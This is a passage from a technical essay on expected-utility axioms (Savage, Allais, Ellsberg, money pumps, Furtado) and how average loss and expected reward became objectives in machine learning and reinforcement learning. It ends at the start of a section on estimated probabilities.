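We can put a number on the engineer's probability of a fault by comparing the fault with events the engineer considers equally likely. Ten tosses of a coin have 1,024 possible sequences. If the engineer doesn't mind which sequence a prize depends on, each has a personal probability of 1/1,024. Suppose the engineer would rather bet on a fault than on 204 of the sequences, but would rather bet on 205 of them than on a fault. The engineer's probability of a fault is then between 0.199 and 0.201, and more tosses would narrow the range.

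Savage's seven axioms ensure that such comparisons are consistent. The first requires preferences between acts to be complete and transitive. The second, the *sure-thing principle*, is that if two acts have the same results when some event happens, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it doesn't. It plays the same role as the independence axiom for lotteries.

The sixth axiom requires the world to be finely divisible, so that changing the result in one small enough piece never reverses a strict preference. *Great Expectations. Part I* (2003) explains that the first five axioms alone do not produce a unique expected-utility representation. A table with only "faulty" and "safe" is too coarse for the sixth axiom, but adding the coin tosses divides it further.

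If a person's preferences satisfy all seven axioms, they follow expected utility for exactly one probability distribution and a utility function that is unique up to scale and origin. *On rereading Savage* (2021) states that the utility function must also be bounded. Squared error, a very common loss in statistics, breaks this condition if errors can be arbitrarily large.

### State-independent utility and small worlds

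Savage's third axiom requires the ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can afford either a swimsuit or a tennis racquet before an outing with friends. The value of having a swimsuit depends on whether they go to the beach or the tennis courts, so a proper outcome has to include the destination, as in "I bring a swimsuit to the beach."

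Savage's theory goes further and assumes that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, we can't infer a person's probabilities separately from their utilities by observing their choices. Suppose one operator thinks the probability of a fault is 0.2 and assigns a loss of 4 to a miss and 1 to a false alarm. Another thinks the probability is 0.5 and assigns a loss of 1 to both errors. The second operator's odds of a fault are four times as high, but the loss from a miss is only a quarter as large, so the two always make the same choices between sounding the alarm and staying silent. Savage's probability is unique only because his theory doesn't let the utility of an outcome vary with the state in a way that offsets a change in probability.

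The theory also requires a complete list of states and outcomes before the decision. Exactly one state must be true, and every way of assigning an outcome to each state counts as an act. The umbrella problem has two states and three outcomes, so it has nine acts, although the walker can choose only two of them. One of the other seven would leave the walker wet if it doesn't rain, and dry without an umbrella if it does.

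*A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) defends these extra acts on the ground that adding hypothetical options need not change anyone's preferences between the real ones. That is reasonable for the walker, but less convincing when an act must produce total bliss for everyone in every state, including one in which a meteor has wiped out humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case to explain an objection by Luce and Suppes.

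Giocoli notes that some later theorists want a state to resolve all uncertainty, including every relevant causal relationship. Nobody can list such states for an ordinary decision, so in practice everyone uses a simplified table, which Savage called a "small world". The axioms can't guarantee that this table is a good one, since the operator could satisfy all seven with a table that omits the possibility of a broken sensor.

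### Allais's lotteries

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed a pair of choices in which many people's preferences seem sensible but break the rule. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, with the following prizes in millions of dollars:

| Lottery | Tickets 1–10 | Ticket 11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
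| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Between A and B, it is tempting to take the certain $100 million. Between C and D, it is tempting to give up one chance in a hundred of winning for a prize five times as large. But let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the utilities of $500 million, $100 million and nothing. Preferring A to B means that

$$y > 0.10x + 0.01z + 0.89y, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.11y > 0.10x + 0.01z$$

Preferring D to C means that

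$$0.10x + 0.90z > 0.11y + 0.89z, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.10x + 0.01z > 0.11y$$

These contradict each other whatever $x$, $y$ and $z$ are, so Bernoulli's point about the value of money can't explain the choices.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg gave an example in which many people's preferences don't fit any single set of probabilities. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn, and a bettor wins $100 if it is a colour they bet on and loses $100 otherwise. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

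Let $b$ be the probability of black, so that the probability of yellow is $2/3-b$, and let $w$ and $l$ be the utilities of winning and losing. The two differences in expected utility are

$$EU(\text{red}) - EU(\text{black}) = \left(\tfrac13 - b\right)(w-l)$$

$$EU(\text{black or yellow}) - EU(\text{red or yellow}) = \left(b - \tfrac13\right)(w-l)$$

Since $w$ is larger than $l$, the first preference requires $b < 1/3$ and the second requires $b > 1/3$, so no single probability of black fits both. In each pair, people pick the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is 1/3 in the first and 2/3 in the second. Some decision rules allow for this preference by using a range of probabilities.

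### Mistakes, missing details or a faulty axiom?

Savage held that choices like these are mistakes, and the layout of Allais's table gives a good reason to agree. In the last column, A and B give the same prize, and so do C and D. Without that column, the two problems are identical. Someone who prefers A to B but D to C is therefore choosing differently because of a prize they would get whichever option they chose.

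Another defence is that the table leaves something out. Getting nothing with lottery B means having turned down a certain fortune, which may feel worse than getting nothing with D. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears, but the difference may have to be large. Suppose getting nothing normally has utility 0, $100 million has utility 1 and $500 million has utility 1.5. For A to be better than B, getting nothing with B must have a utility below −4, so the disappointment must lower utility by more than four times as much as winning $100 million raises it. If $500 million has a utility of only 1.11, a drop of just over 0.1 is enough.

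Redescribing outcomes can also make the axioms impossible to violate, since any pattern of choices will fit them if one divides the outcomes finely enough. The philosopher John Broome therefore counted two outcomes as different only if the difference justifies preferring one to the other. With this restriction, the theory can again rule out some patterns of choice, but someone has to decide which differences justify a preference, and the axioms provide no basis for that decision.

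Others think the axioms are too strong. In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak published a theory that adds a person's attitude to risk to probabilities and utilities. It values a gamble by starting with the utility of the worst prize and adding each possible improvement in utility, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. Expected utility uses the chance itself, while a cautious person might use its square. With the square, and utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5 again, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5, or about 0.985. C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, and D is worth 0.10² × 1.5 = 0.015. This person therefore prefers A to B and D to C, as in Allais's example, and the theory explains this without appealing to disappointment.

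Ellsberg's urn is the harder case for Savage. Both bets in each pair give the same result if a yellow ball is drawn, so under the sure-thing principle that result should not affect the choice. But changing it from a loss to a win also changes which bet has known odds. Calling the usual choices a mistake assumes that known odds have no value in themselves, which people who make those choices deny. Denœux judges that the expected utility rule is widely accepted as a standard when probabilities are known, whereas critics have questioned the relevance of Savage's axioms.

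### Money pumps

Another way to defend the axioms is to show that people who break them lose money. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 with a choice of three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B for its prestige, B to C for the same reason, and C to A because the difference in pay is now large enough to matter. The dean charges $20 for each swap from A to C, C to B and B back to A, which leaves the academic with the original contract and $60 less.

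An academic who knows the whole plan can avoid being exploited by stopping at C, because they foresee that after reaching B they would pay to return to A. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers. The dean first offers to end the matter for a small fee, leaving the academic with A. If the academic refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B, and if they refuse again, to swap A for C. The academic would take C at the last step, so the second step is effectively a choice between B and C, and they would take B. The first step is then a choice between B and A minus the fee, so they pay the fee, even though they could have kept A for free by refusing every offer.

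The academic could resolve to refuse everything, but keeping to that plan would mean turning down C at the last step while preferring it to A. Gustafsson also assumes that rational preferences mustn't lead to trouble in any possible situation, however unlikely such a dean may be. Someone who cares only about practical harm can reject that assumption. The argument still shows that cyclic preferences are a poor guide to action, even for someone who thinks ahead.

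Some cyclic preferences seem reasonable when each step is considered alone. In a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn, a man wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000 and receives $10,000 for each permanent step up. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so every step looks worth taking. At the top he has $10 million and is in such agony that he would rather have stayed at 0. The example shows how someone could come to have cyclic preferences, but it gives little reason to act on them one step at a time.

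Gustafsson offers money pumps for completeness and independence as well. For continuity he finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

### Options that resist comparison

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) notes that completeness has had critics from the start, including Savage. The usual defence is that people do make choices in the end, but making a choice doesn't show that someone prefers the chosen option or is indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, an electrician who has no view on whether she would rather be a singer or an astronaut. If she were indifferent, a $100 bonus for singing would make her prefer it. It doesn't, so her preferences are incomplete.

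Such a gap looks exploitable, because Jane could swap singing with the bonus for being an astronaut, then swap that for singing without the bonus, and end up $100 worse off. The essay *there are no coherence theorems* proposes avoiding this by never choosing an option worse than one already turned down. After giving up singing with the bonus, Jane would refuse to sing without it and would become an astronaut.

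Gustafsson rejects such policies because he holds that only the options still open should matter, and the bonus is no longer on offer by the second swap. But Jane is in a better position than the academic, who has to turn down a preferred contract to avoid losing money. Jane can follow her policy without ever acting against a preference, because she has none between being an astronaut and singing without the bonus. Money pumps are therefore a much stronger argument against cyclic preferences than for completeness. The essay adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so much of his case depends on establishing it.

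A weaker requirement is that the gaps can be filled in so that all the axioms hold. Jane meets it, while Quinn's man doesn't. But there are many ways to fill in Jane's gaps, so her preferences fit many utility functions and may not single out a best act. Also, if she were forced to choose between the two careers, a system that learns utilities from such choices would infer a preference she doesn't have.

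### Looking like a maximiser and having reason to be one

Both theorems prove that people whose preferences satisfy the axioms choose *as if* they were maximising expected utility. To conclude that anyone ought to maximise it, one must also show that rationality requires the axioms. The arguments about Allais, Ellsberg and money pumps are over whether it does.

The theorem does not establish that these people really have the probabilities and utilities it assigns to them. Anyone who maximises $\sum p\,u$ also maximises $\sum \sqrt{q}\,u$, where $q=p^2$. One could therefore say that someone believes in a fault to degree 0.09 and in its absence to degree 0.49, and combines these numbers by an unusual rule. They would make the same choices as someone who maximises expected utility with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. Meacham and Weisberg conclude in *Rejecting Representationalism* that representation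 theorems neither explain what beliefs and utilities are nor justify maximising expected utility.

Someone who accepts the axioms and has firm views about a few simple gambles can still use the theorems to work out what to do in a complicated case. Designers of learning systems usually work in the opposite direction, writing down the reward first. *Von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage Theorems for Causal Decision Making* (Gonzalez-Soto, Sucar and Escalante, 2019) describes the two theorems as the basis of many techniques in artificial intelligence, including reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns to act so as to maximise expected reward. A perfect maximiser would satisfy the axioms automatically. It would satisfy them even if the designer had accidentally swapped the losses for misses and false alarms, so consistency with the axioms is no evidence that the utilities or the probabilities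 are right.

### Furtado's axioms for Wald's theory

Savage's axioms concern acts, while Wald compared decision rules that use data. Furtado (2022), in *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory*, supplies axioms for Wald's setting. They apply to preferences between pairs, each consisting of a decision rule and an experiment that produces its data.

There are six basic axioms. Preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must be continuous. Only the probabilities of the final acts in each state may matter, whichever rule and experiment produced them. If two pairs differ in only one state, the choice between them depends on that state alone. A pair that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. And if the state is known, preferences satisfy independence. Furtado proves that these axioms hold exactly when a person ranks the pairs by

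$$V(\delta,P) = I\big(r(\delta,P)\big)$$

where $\delta$ is the rule, $P$ the experiment and $r$ the risk function, written here in utilities instead of losses. The function $I$ turns the whole risk function into a single score. It must be continuous, and it must never fall when the risk function improves in some states and gets worse in none.

Wald's framework therefore contains only part of expected utility theory. Within each state, the person averages over the data as von Neumann and Morgenstern require. Between states, $I$ can be an average under a prior, the worst case or many other functions. Furtado compares states to goods in a shopping basket. With a prior, a gain in one state can always make up for a loss in another at a fixed rate, whereas with minimax only the worst state counts.

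To get a prior, Furtado adds a technical continuity condition and an axiom called Mixture Independence, which requires that if one rule is at least as good as another, mixing both with a third rule in the same proportions doesn't reverse the order. Minimax violates this axiom in the alarm example. Following the signal has a worst-case risk of 0.8 and always sounding the alarm has one of 1, so minimax prefers following the signal. Mixing each half and half with following the signal leaves the first at 0.8 but gives the second risks of 0.65 and 0.4, so minimax then prefers the second mixture. Someone who likes this kind of hedging has no reason to accept the axiom, and without it Wald's framework doesn't require them to have a prior.

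Even with the axiom, Furtado's prior is unique only once the utility function is fixed, because utilities in this setting may depend on the state. The same problem arose with the two operators.

One of Furtado's illustrations is wrong, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. Furtado claims that a policymaker who strictly prefers different significance levels (the accepted probability of a false positive) for different sample sizes must violate the axioms. But people who maximise expected utility routinely have such preferences. If 20% of machines are faulty, the best rule with one sensor reading is to follow it, which gives a false alarm rate of 30%. With three independent readings, the best rule is to follow the majority, which gives 21.6%. Furtado's argument requires a rule that uses only the smaller sample and keeps its miss rate, but achieves the lower false alarm rate of the larger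 sample. No such rule exists here, because with one reading, cutting false alarms to 21.6% raises the miss rate from 20% to at least 42.4%.

Minimax regret doesn't fit the framework, because its ranking of two options can depend on what else is available. In Denœux's example of company shares, the second share has a maximum regret of 26 and the fourth has 27, so the rule picks the second. Adding another share that does very well in one scenario and badly in the other two raises the second share's maximum regret to 30 and leaves the fourth's at 27. The rule now picks the fourth, even though the new share is a poor choice, with a maximum regret of 49. Savage had proposed regret as the repair for Wald's minimax, but it violates the first requirement of his own axioms, that choices come from a single ranking of the options.

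## How average loss became the objective of machine learning

Savage left the choice of a prior to the decision maker, but in machine learning the weights on the states usually come from data. Suppose a factory has records of 1,000 machines, 200 of them faulty. The alarm's sensor gave a positive signal for 160 of the faulty machines and for 240 of the 800 safe ones. With the usual losses of 4 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, following the signal would have given a total loss of 40 × 4 + 240 × 1 = 400, or an average of 0.4 per machine. The average loss would have been 0.8 if the alarm never sounded, 0.8 if it always sounded, and 1.2 if it sounded only when the signal was negative.

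An algorithm that picks the rule with the lowest average loss on these records will choose to follow the signal, which is also the Bayes rule for a 20% prior probability of a fault. Nobody had to state that prior, because a fifth of the machines in the records are faulty. This procedure is called *empirical risk minimisation*, and most of machine learning uses some version of it.

### From the perceptron to general losses

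Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, sorts cases into two classes. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses the class by the sign of the total. After each mistake, the learning algorithm moves the weights towards the correct answer. A 1962 proof showed that if some set of weights classifies every training case correctly, the algorithm will find one. In their survey of training objectives, *Learning criteria going beyond the usual risk*, Holland and Tanabe (2021) take this result as the natural starting point for a history of learning theory.

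The proof covers only the training cases, while users care about new ones. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out when the error frequencies measured in a sample will be close to the true error probabilities for a whole set of classifiers. Probability theorists in the West knew this work, but according to Holland and Tanabe most computer scientists there didn't until the late 1980s. Leslie Valiant had not come across it when he published his own theory in 1984. He wanted algorithms whose results are "probably approximately correct", meaning very likely to be close to the best attainable, and he was particularly interested in how much computation this takes.

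These early results were mostly about counting errors, but Vapnik's general theory allowed any loss function. Among computer scientists, the emphasis on average loss came largely from David Haussler, who generalised Valiant's model using statistical decision theory.

### Test risk and Wald's risk

Let $f$ be a model, $Z$ a case, $\ell(f;Z)$ the model's loss on that case, and $\mu$ the unknown distribution that produces the cases. The model's *test risk* is its average loss on new cases:

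$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mu}\,[\ell(f;Z)]$$

Since nobody knows $\mu$, nobody can calculate this directly. Empirical risk minimisation replaces it with the average over $n$ training cases and picks the candidate for which that average is lowest:

$$\hat R_n(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f;Z_i), \qquad f_n\in\arg\min_f \hat R_n(f)$$

Wald averaged the loss over the samples that might turn up under a fixed state, whereas test risk is the average loss of a fixed model over new cases, whose states may differ.

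Learning still fits Wald's framework if the unknown state is the whole distribution $\mu$ and the decision is which model to use. As Holland and Tanabe point out, Wald's "loss" then corresponds to the chosen model's test risk, and his "risk" to the average of that test risk over possible training sets. Learning theorists usually replace this second average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, they require

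$$P\Big(R(f_n)\le \inf_f R(f)+\varepsilon\Big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

so that only a fraction $\delta$ of training sets may lead to a model that is worse than the best candidate by more than $\varepsilon$.

### The gap between training loss and test risk

Training loss tends to understate the chosen model's loss on new cases, because the algorithm chose that model for doing well on the training cases. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 alarms on the same ten machines, and each alarm decides by tossing a coin. The chance that at least one alarm gets all ten right is about 62%, but that alarm will still be wrong about half the time on new machines.

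The theory therefore needs training loss to be close to test risk for every candidate at once. Let $f^*$ be the candidate with the lowest test risk. Then

$$R(f_n)-R(f^*)=\big[R(f_n)-\hat R_n(f_n)\big]+\big[\hat R_n(f_n)-\hat R_n(f^*)\big]+\big[\hat R_n(f^*)-R(f^*)\big]$$

$$\le\ 2\,\sup_f\big|\hat R_n(f)-R(f)\big|$$

The middle bracket can't be positive, since $f_n$ has the lowest training loss. Neither of the other two can exceed the largest gap between training loss and test risk among the candidates. If every candidate's training loss is within 0.05 of its test risk, the chosen model's test risk is within 0.1 of the lowest among the candidates.

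The size of the largest gap depends on how flexible the set of candidates is. For two-class problems, a standard measure is the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis: the largest number of cases that the candidates can sort into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines drawn on a plot of two sensor readings can do this for three points but not for four, so their VC dimension is 3. Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, gives a bound for the error rate. With probability at least $1-\eta$, every candidate satisfies

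$$R(f)<\hat R_n(f)+\sqrt{\frac{d\,\big(\ln(2n/d)+1\big)-\ln\eta}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension. (Other versions have slightly different constants.) For the straight lines and $\eta=0.05$, the square root is about 0.16 with 1,000 training cases and 0.02 with 100,000. If $d$ is as large as $n$, it is above 1, which is useless as a limit on an error rate. Large neural networks often predict well even when this bound gives no reason to expect it, so their success needs another explanation.

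Vapnik's remedy for small samples was to minimise the sum of the training loss and this margin, which penalises flexible sets of models. He reported results on handwritten and printed digits from US mail, with 9,709 training cases and 2,007 test cases. A neural network trained on average loss alone got 5.1% of the test cases wrong. With the same network, two versions of the remedy reduced this to 4.1% and 3.95%. The error rate for people was about 2.5%. Minimising training loss alone therefore isn't always the best way to achieve low test risk.

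### What replaces the prior

Vapnik's bound holds for any $\mu$, so it requires no prior over distributions. It does require the training and new cases to be independent draws from the same distribution.

"The same distribution" means that the new cases have the same mix of states as the old ones. If the factory's alarm is moved to another site where only 5% of machines are faulty, never sounding it has a lower average loss than following the signal. Following the signal still does better on the old records, and a million more records from the original factory would only strengthen the evidence for that rule. Machine-learning researchers call this change *distribution shift*.

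Independence matters because the bound depends on the number of cases. A thousand hourly readings from one machine may all reflect a single fault, so they provide much less evidence about other machines than a thousand readings from separate machines.

Assuming independent draws from one distribution avoids Wald's difficulty with priors, because the proportions come from records that anyone can inspect. But the assumption is also a factual claim about the future, which may be false. The guarantee is also relative to the candidate models, so if they are all poor, the algorithm will reliably find a poor one.

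### Surrogate losses

Minimising the number of errors directly is often impractical. The *zero-one loss* is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, so a small change in a model's weights usually leaves the loss unchanged and doesn't show which way to adjust them. Algorithms therefore often minimise a *surrogate loss*, which is easier to minimise, as the reference article *Empirical risk minimization* explains.

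One example is the *hinge loss*. Let the true class $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the model give each case a score $f(x)$ whose sign is its prediction. The hinge loss is

$$\max\{0,\ 1-y\,f(x)\}$$

It is zero only if the prediction is right by a margin of at least 1, and it grows steadily as the score moves in the wrong direction.

A model can have a lower surrogate loss than another and still make more mistakes. Suppose one model classifies nine of ten cases correctly with a wide margin but gives the tenth a score of 9 on the wrong side. Its average hinge loss is 10/10 = 1. Another classifies six correctly with a wide margin and gets four wrong by only 0.1 each, so its average is 4.4/10 = 0.44. The second model has the lower hinge loss, although it makes four times as many errors. Minimising hinge loss leads to the lowest error rate when there is enough data and the set of models is flexible enough,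 but real projects may not meet either condition.

Wald wanted the loss function to reflect the purpose of the investigation, but a surrogate reflects what is easy to optimise.

### Log loss and language models

The *log loss* is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. It is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. Minimising its average over the training data is the same as choosing the model that makes those data most probable. This is the classical method of maximum likelihood, which Vapnik counts as a case of empirical risk minimisation.

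Developers pretrain language models on this loss. The model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its average loss over a text of $n$ tokens is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ln q(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Average log loss measures how well the model predicts text, regardless of how its errors affect anyone's welfare. Suppose a leaflet gives a dose as "5 mg", and the model assigns the token "5" a probability of 0.9. Its loss on that token is 0.105, whether the remaining 0.1 went to the harmless variant "five" or to a tenfold overdose. If the leaflet contains a dangerous misprint, the model lowers its loss by predicting the misprint.

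Average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data distribution. Pretraining can therefore help provide the probabilities that the expected utility rule requires, but the utilities have to come from another source.

### Why the mean?

Suppose model A has a loss of 1 on every case, while model B has a loss of 0.5 on 95% of cases and 8 on the other 5%. B's mean loss is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.875, so B has the lower test risk, even though its loss on the worst 5% of cases is eight times A's.

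Averages over the worst cases are known as *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, a measure that comes from finance. For a level $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the CVaR of a random loss $L$ is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(L)=\min_\theta\left\{\theta+\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[\max(0,\,L-\theta)]}{1-\beta}\right\}$$

With $\beta=0.95$, this is the average of the worst 5% of losses. For model B, $\theta=0.5$ gives 0.5 + 0.375/0.05 = 8. A simpler definition averages all losses at or above the 95th percentile, but it works only for continuous distributions. B's 95th percentile is 0.5, which is also its smallest loss, so the simpler definition would give the ordinary mean. The longer formula also lets an algorithm adjust $\theta$ and the model's weights together.

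Holland and Tanabe survey many other ways to reduce a distribution of losses to one number. Some of them favour A and some favour B:

| Criterion | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 0.5 | B |
| Mean | 1 | 0.875 | B |
| Mean plus standard deviation | 1 | 2.51 | A |
| Tilted risk, $\gamma=1$ | 1 | 5.01 | A |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 1 | 8 | A |

The *tilted risk* is $\frac1\gamma\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\gamma L}]$, which gives large losses extra weight when $\gamma$ is positive. Lowering $\gamma$ from 1 to 0.05 reduces B's score to 0.95 and makes B the better model. CVaR is the average loss over a chosen percentage of the worst cases, and that choice also determines which model is better. A is better below 75%, and B is better above it.

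Other criteria weight each loss by its rank, distort probabilities the way people do, or take the worst average over a range of possible distributions. One family does the opposite of CVaR and reduces the weight of the largest losses. This makes sense when a few very large values, perhaps recording errors, make the sample average an unreliable estimate of the true average. An engineer should give B's losses of 8 less weight if she suspects they are sensor glitches, but not if she thinks they are explosions.

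Holland and Tanabe attribute the mean's dominance partly to convenience, since it is intuitive and easy to analyse and implement. They accept that the best criterion for a given problem is often unclear. The alternatives also have practical drawbacks. With 1,000 training cases, CVaR at the 95% level depends mainly on the worst 50, so it is harder to estimate than the mean. Switching to CVaR also changes very little under zero-one loss. If the error rate is $e$, CVaR at level $\beta$ is the smaller of 1 and $e/(1-\beta)$, so a model with a lower error rate never has a higher CVaR. Someone concerned about severe errors needs a loss function that distinguishes them from mild ones.

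### If the loss were a true utility scale

A defender of the mean can reply that the numbers 0.5, 1 and 8 should already express how bad the results are. On a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, they mean that the decision maker prefers a gamble between losses of 0.5 and 8 to a certain loss of 1 as long as the chance of 8 is below 1/15, or about 6.7%. Model B has a 5% chance of the bad result, so someone with these utilities should prefer it. Anyone who still prefers A must assign the bad result a loss above 10.5 instead of 8, and the mean then favours A too. Applying CVaR to losses that already measure utility would count the aversion to bad results twice.

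CVaR also conflicts with the independence axiom. Suppose half of all cases have a loss of 8 whichever model the engineer installs, and the models differ only on the other half. The worst 5% of cases then have a loss of 8 under either model, so CVaR rates A and B equally, although it strongly favoured A before. Savage criticised Wald's minimax for the same kind of sensitivity to unavoidable losses. Someone who follows Buchak in rejecting independence may still want to give bad results extra weight, but the fact that the results are bad is not enough to justify doing so.

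The reply is sound for losses that measure utility, but few training losses do. Nobody derived the hinge loss or the log loss from a person's choices between gambles, so the axioms give no reason to average them rather than summarise them another way. The best repair is to use a loss function that measures how bad each error is in practice. Where nobody can specify that, checking the worst cases separately is a sensible precaution.

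The reply also assumes that one decision maker bears all the losses. If the cases are patients and B's 5% all belong to one ethnic group, that group is worse off under B despite the lower mean. Holland and Tanabe describe a criterion that minimises the highest average loss of any group. Here that loss would be 1 for A and 8 for B. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern one person's preferences and don't determine how to weigh one patient's loss against another's.

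### Expected reward over time

In reinforcement learning, the quantity to average is a total over a sequence of decisions. An agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts and receives a number called a *reward*. It learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, and in the standard version it seeks the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected discounted reward:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\big]$$

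The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives in five steps counts as 5.9.

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* (2004) is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that whether this is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) defines a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories (sequences of observations and actions).

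If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can simply be the amount by which it raises that utility. This makes the hypothesis true but not very useful, because the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Standard algorithms use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the latest experience. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent the preferences exactly when they also satisfy a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of utility, the axiom is that putting the same step $x$ in front of two futures $A$ and $B$ multiplies the difference between them by a factor from 0 to 1:

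$$u(x\cdot A)-u(x\cdot B)=\gamma(x)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big]$$

The utility of a step $x$ followed by a history $h$ is then $r(x)+\gamma(x)u(h)$, the reward for the step plus the discounted utility of the rest. The discount factor $\gamma(x)$ may differ from step to step.

The axiom fails if an earlier step can reverse a preference about what comes next. Suppose a robot should inspect each of two machines once. Whichever it inspects first, it should go to the other next. A reward that depends only on the machine in front of the robot can't express this preference. The designer can easily fix this by adding a list of the machines already inspected to the robot's observation and rewarding the robot for inspecting a new one.

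Rewards are also less flexible than utilities. Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change any decision, but adding the same amount to every reward can. A robot that receives −1 for each step until it reaches its destination does best by arriving as quickly as possible. If the designer adds 2 to each of these rewards, the robot receives 1 per step and does best by never arriving.

### Goals that one reward cannot express

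A year before that theorem, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) had defined a task in other ways, including as a set of acceptable policies. It proved that for some tasks in some environments, no Markov reward makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. One such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If moving left everywhere and moving up everywhere are both optimal, then left and up are both optimal on every square, so a policy that mixes them, which the task rules out, is optimal too. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) overstates this result by implying that every finite environment contains an inexpressible task. An environment with one state and one action does not, because it has only one policy and any reward makes that policy optimal.

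Abel and colleagues also tested random tasks in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible, and expressible tasks became rarer as the acceptable policies became less alike. They gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it requires a full description of the environment. A task that is expressible in each of two environments may still have no single reward that works in both.

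Some of their counterexamples are weak objections to the reward hypothesis. In one, the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues treat such policies as equally good because they lead to identical histories, which is reasonable if goals are about what happens.

Goals that violate the original four axioms are harder to accommodate. A reward function ranks everything on one scale, so it can't express a goal whose parts can't be compared, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. A designer who has no view on how much privacy to give up for a given gain in safety must still choose numbers that imply an answer.

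Goals with limits can violate independence. Suppose a company wants as many deliveries as possible from a robot, provided the chance of an accident is at most 1%. With plan A the robot makes 10 deliveries with a 1% chance of an accident, and with plan B it makes 12 with a 1.5% chance, so the company prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot follows the plan or takes a safe route with 5 deliveries and no accidents. With A the robot averages 7.5 deliveries with a 0.5% chance of an accident, and with B it averages 8.5 with a 0.75% chance. Both are within the limit, so the company prefers B. A fixed penalty for accidents can't produce both preferences, because the first requires a penalty worth more than 400 deliveries and the second requires one worth less.

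*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that the drives of living things are minimum requirements rather than quantities to maximise. But a strict limit can also be a way to avoid stating a trade-off. If a 1% chance of an accident is acceptable, it is hard to see why no number of extra deliveries could justify raising it to 1.01%.

Giving up continuity instead allows strict priorities. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study rewards whose components are ranked by importance, so that a lower one matters only if the higher ones are tied. They show that the best policies keep many convenient properties of the single-reward case, unlike policies under limits like the company's. The drawback is extreme caution. If safety comes strictly before deliveries, the robot should stay in the depot whenever leaving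 adds even the smallest chance of an accident.

Aversion to variable results is another reason to question the mean as an objective. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses a second result, either 0 or 1. Suppose the two random results are equally likely, and the goal is to maximize the mean total minus three times the total's variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of the first result guarantees a total of 1 and scores 1. The agent must remember the first result to follow the best policy, so Bowling and colleagues classify the problem as a violation of their fifth axiom and propose adding that result to the state.

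That produces the right behaviour in this example, but the goal also violates independence. A certain total of 1 scores higher than a certain total of 0, yet an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, below a certain 0. No reward maximised in expectation can produce that ranking, however much the agent remembers, and it is hard to see why anyone would want the ranking.

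## Estimated probabilities and the decisions built on them

A decision maker with a suitable loss function still needs probabilities. In machine learning these usually come from a model, and the system treats the model's estimates as exact. Manski calls this practice as-if optimisation.

### What a wrong estimate costs

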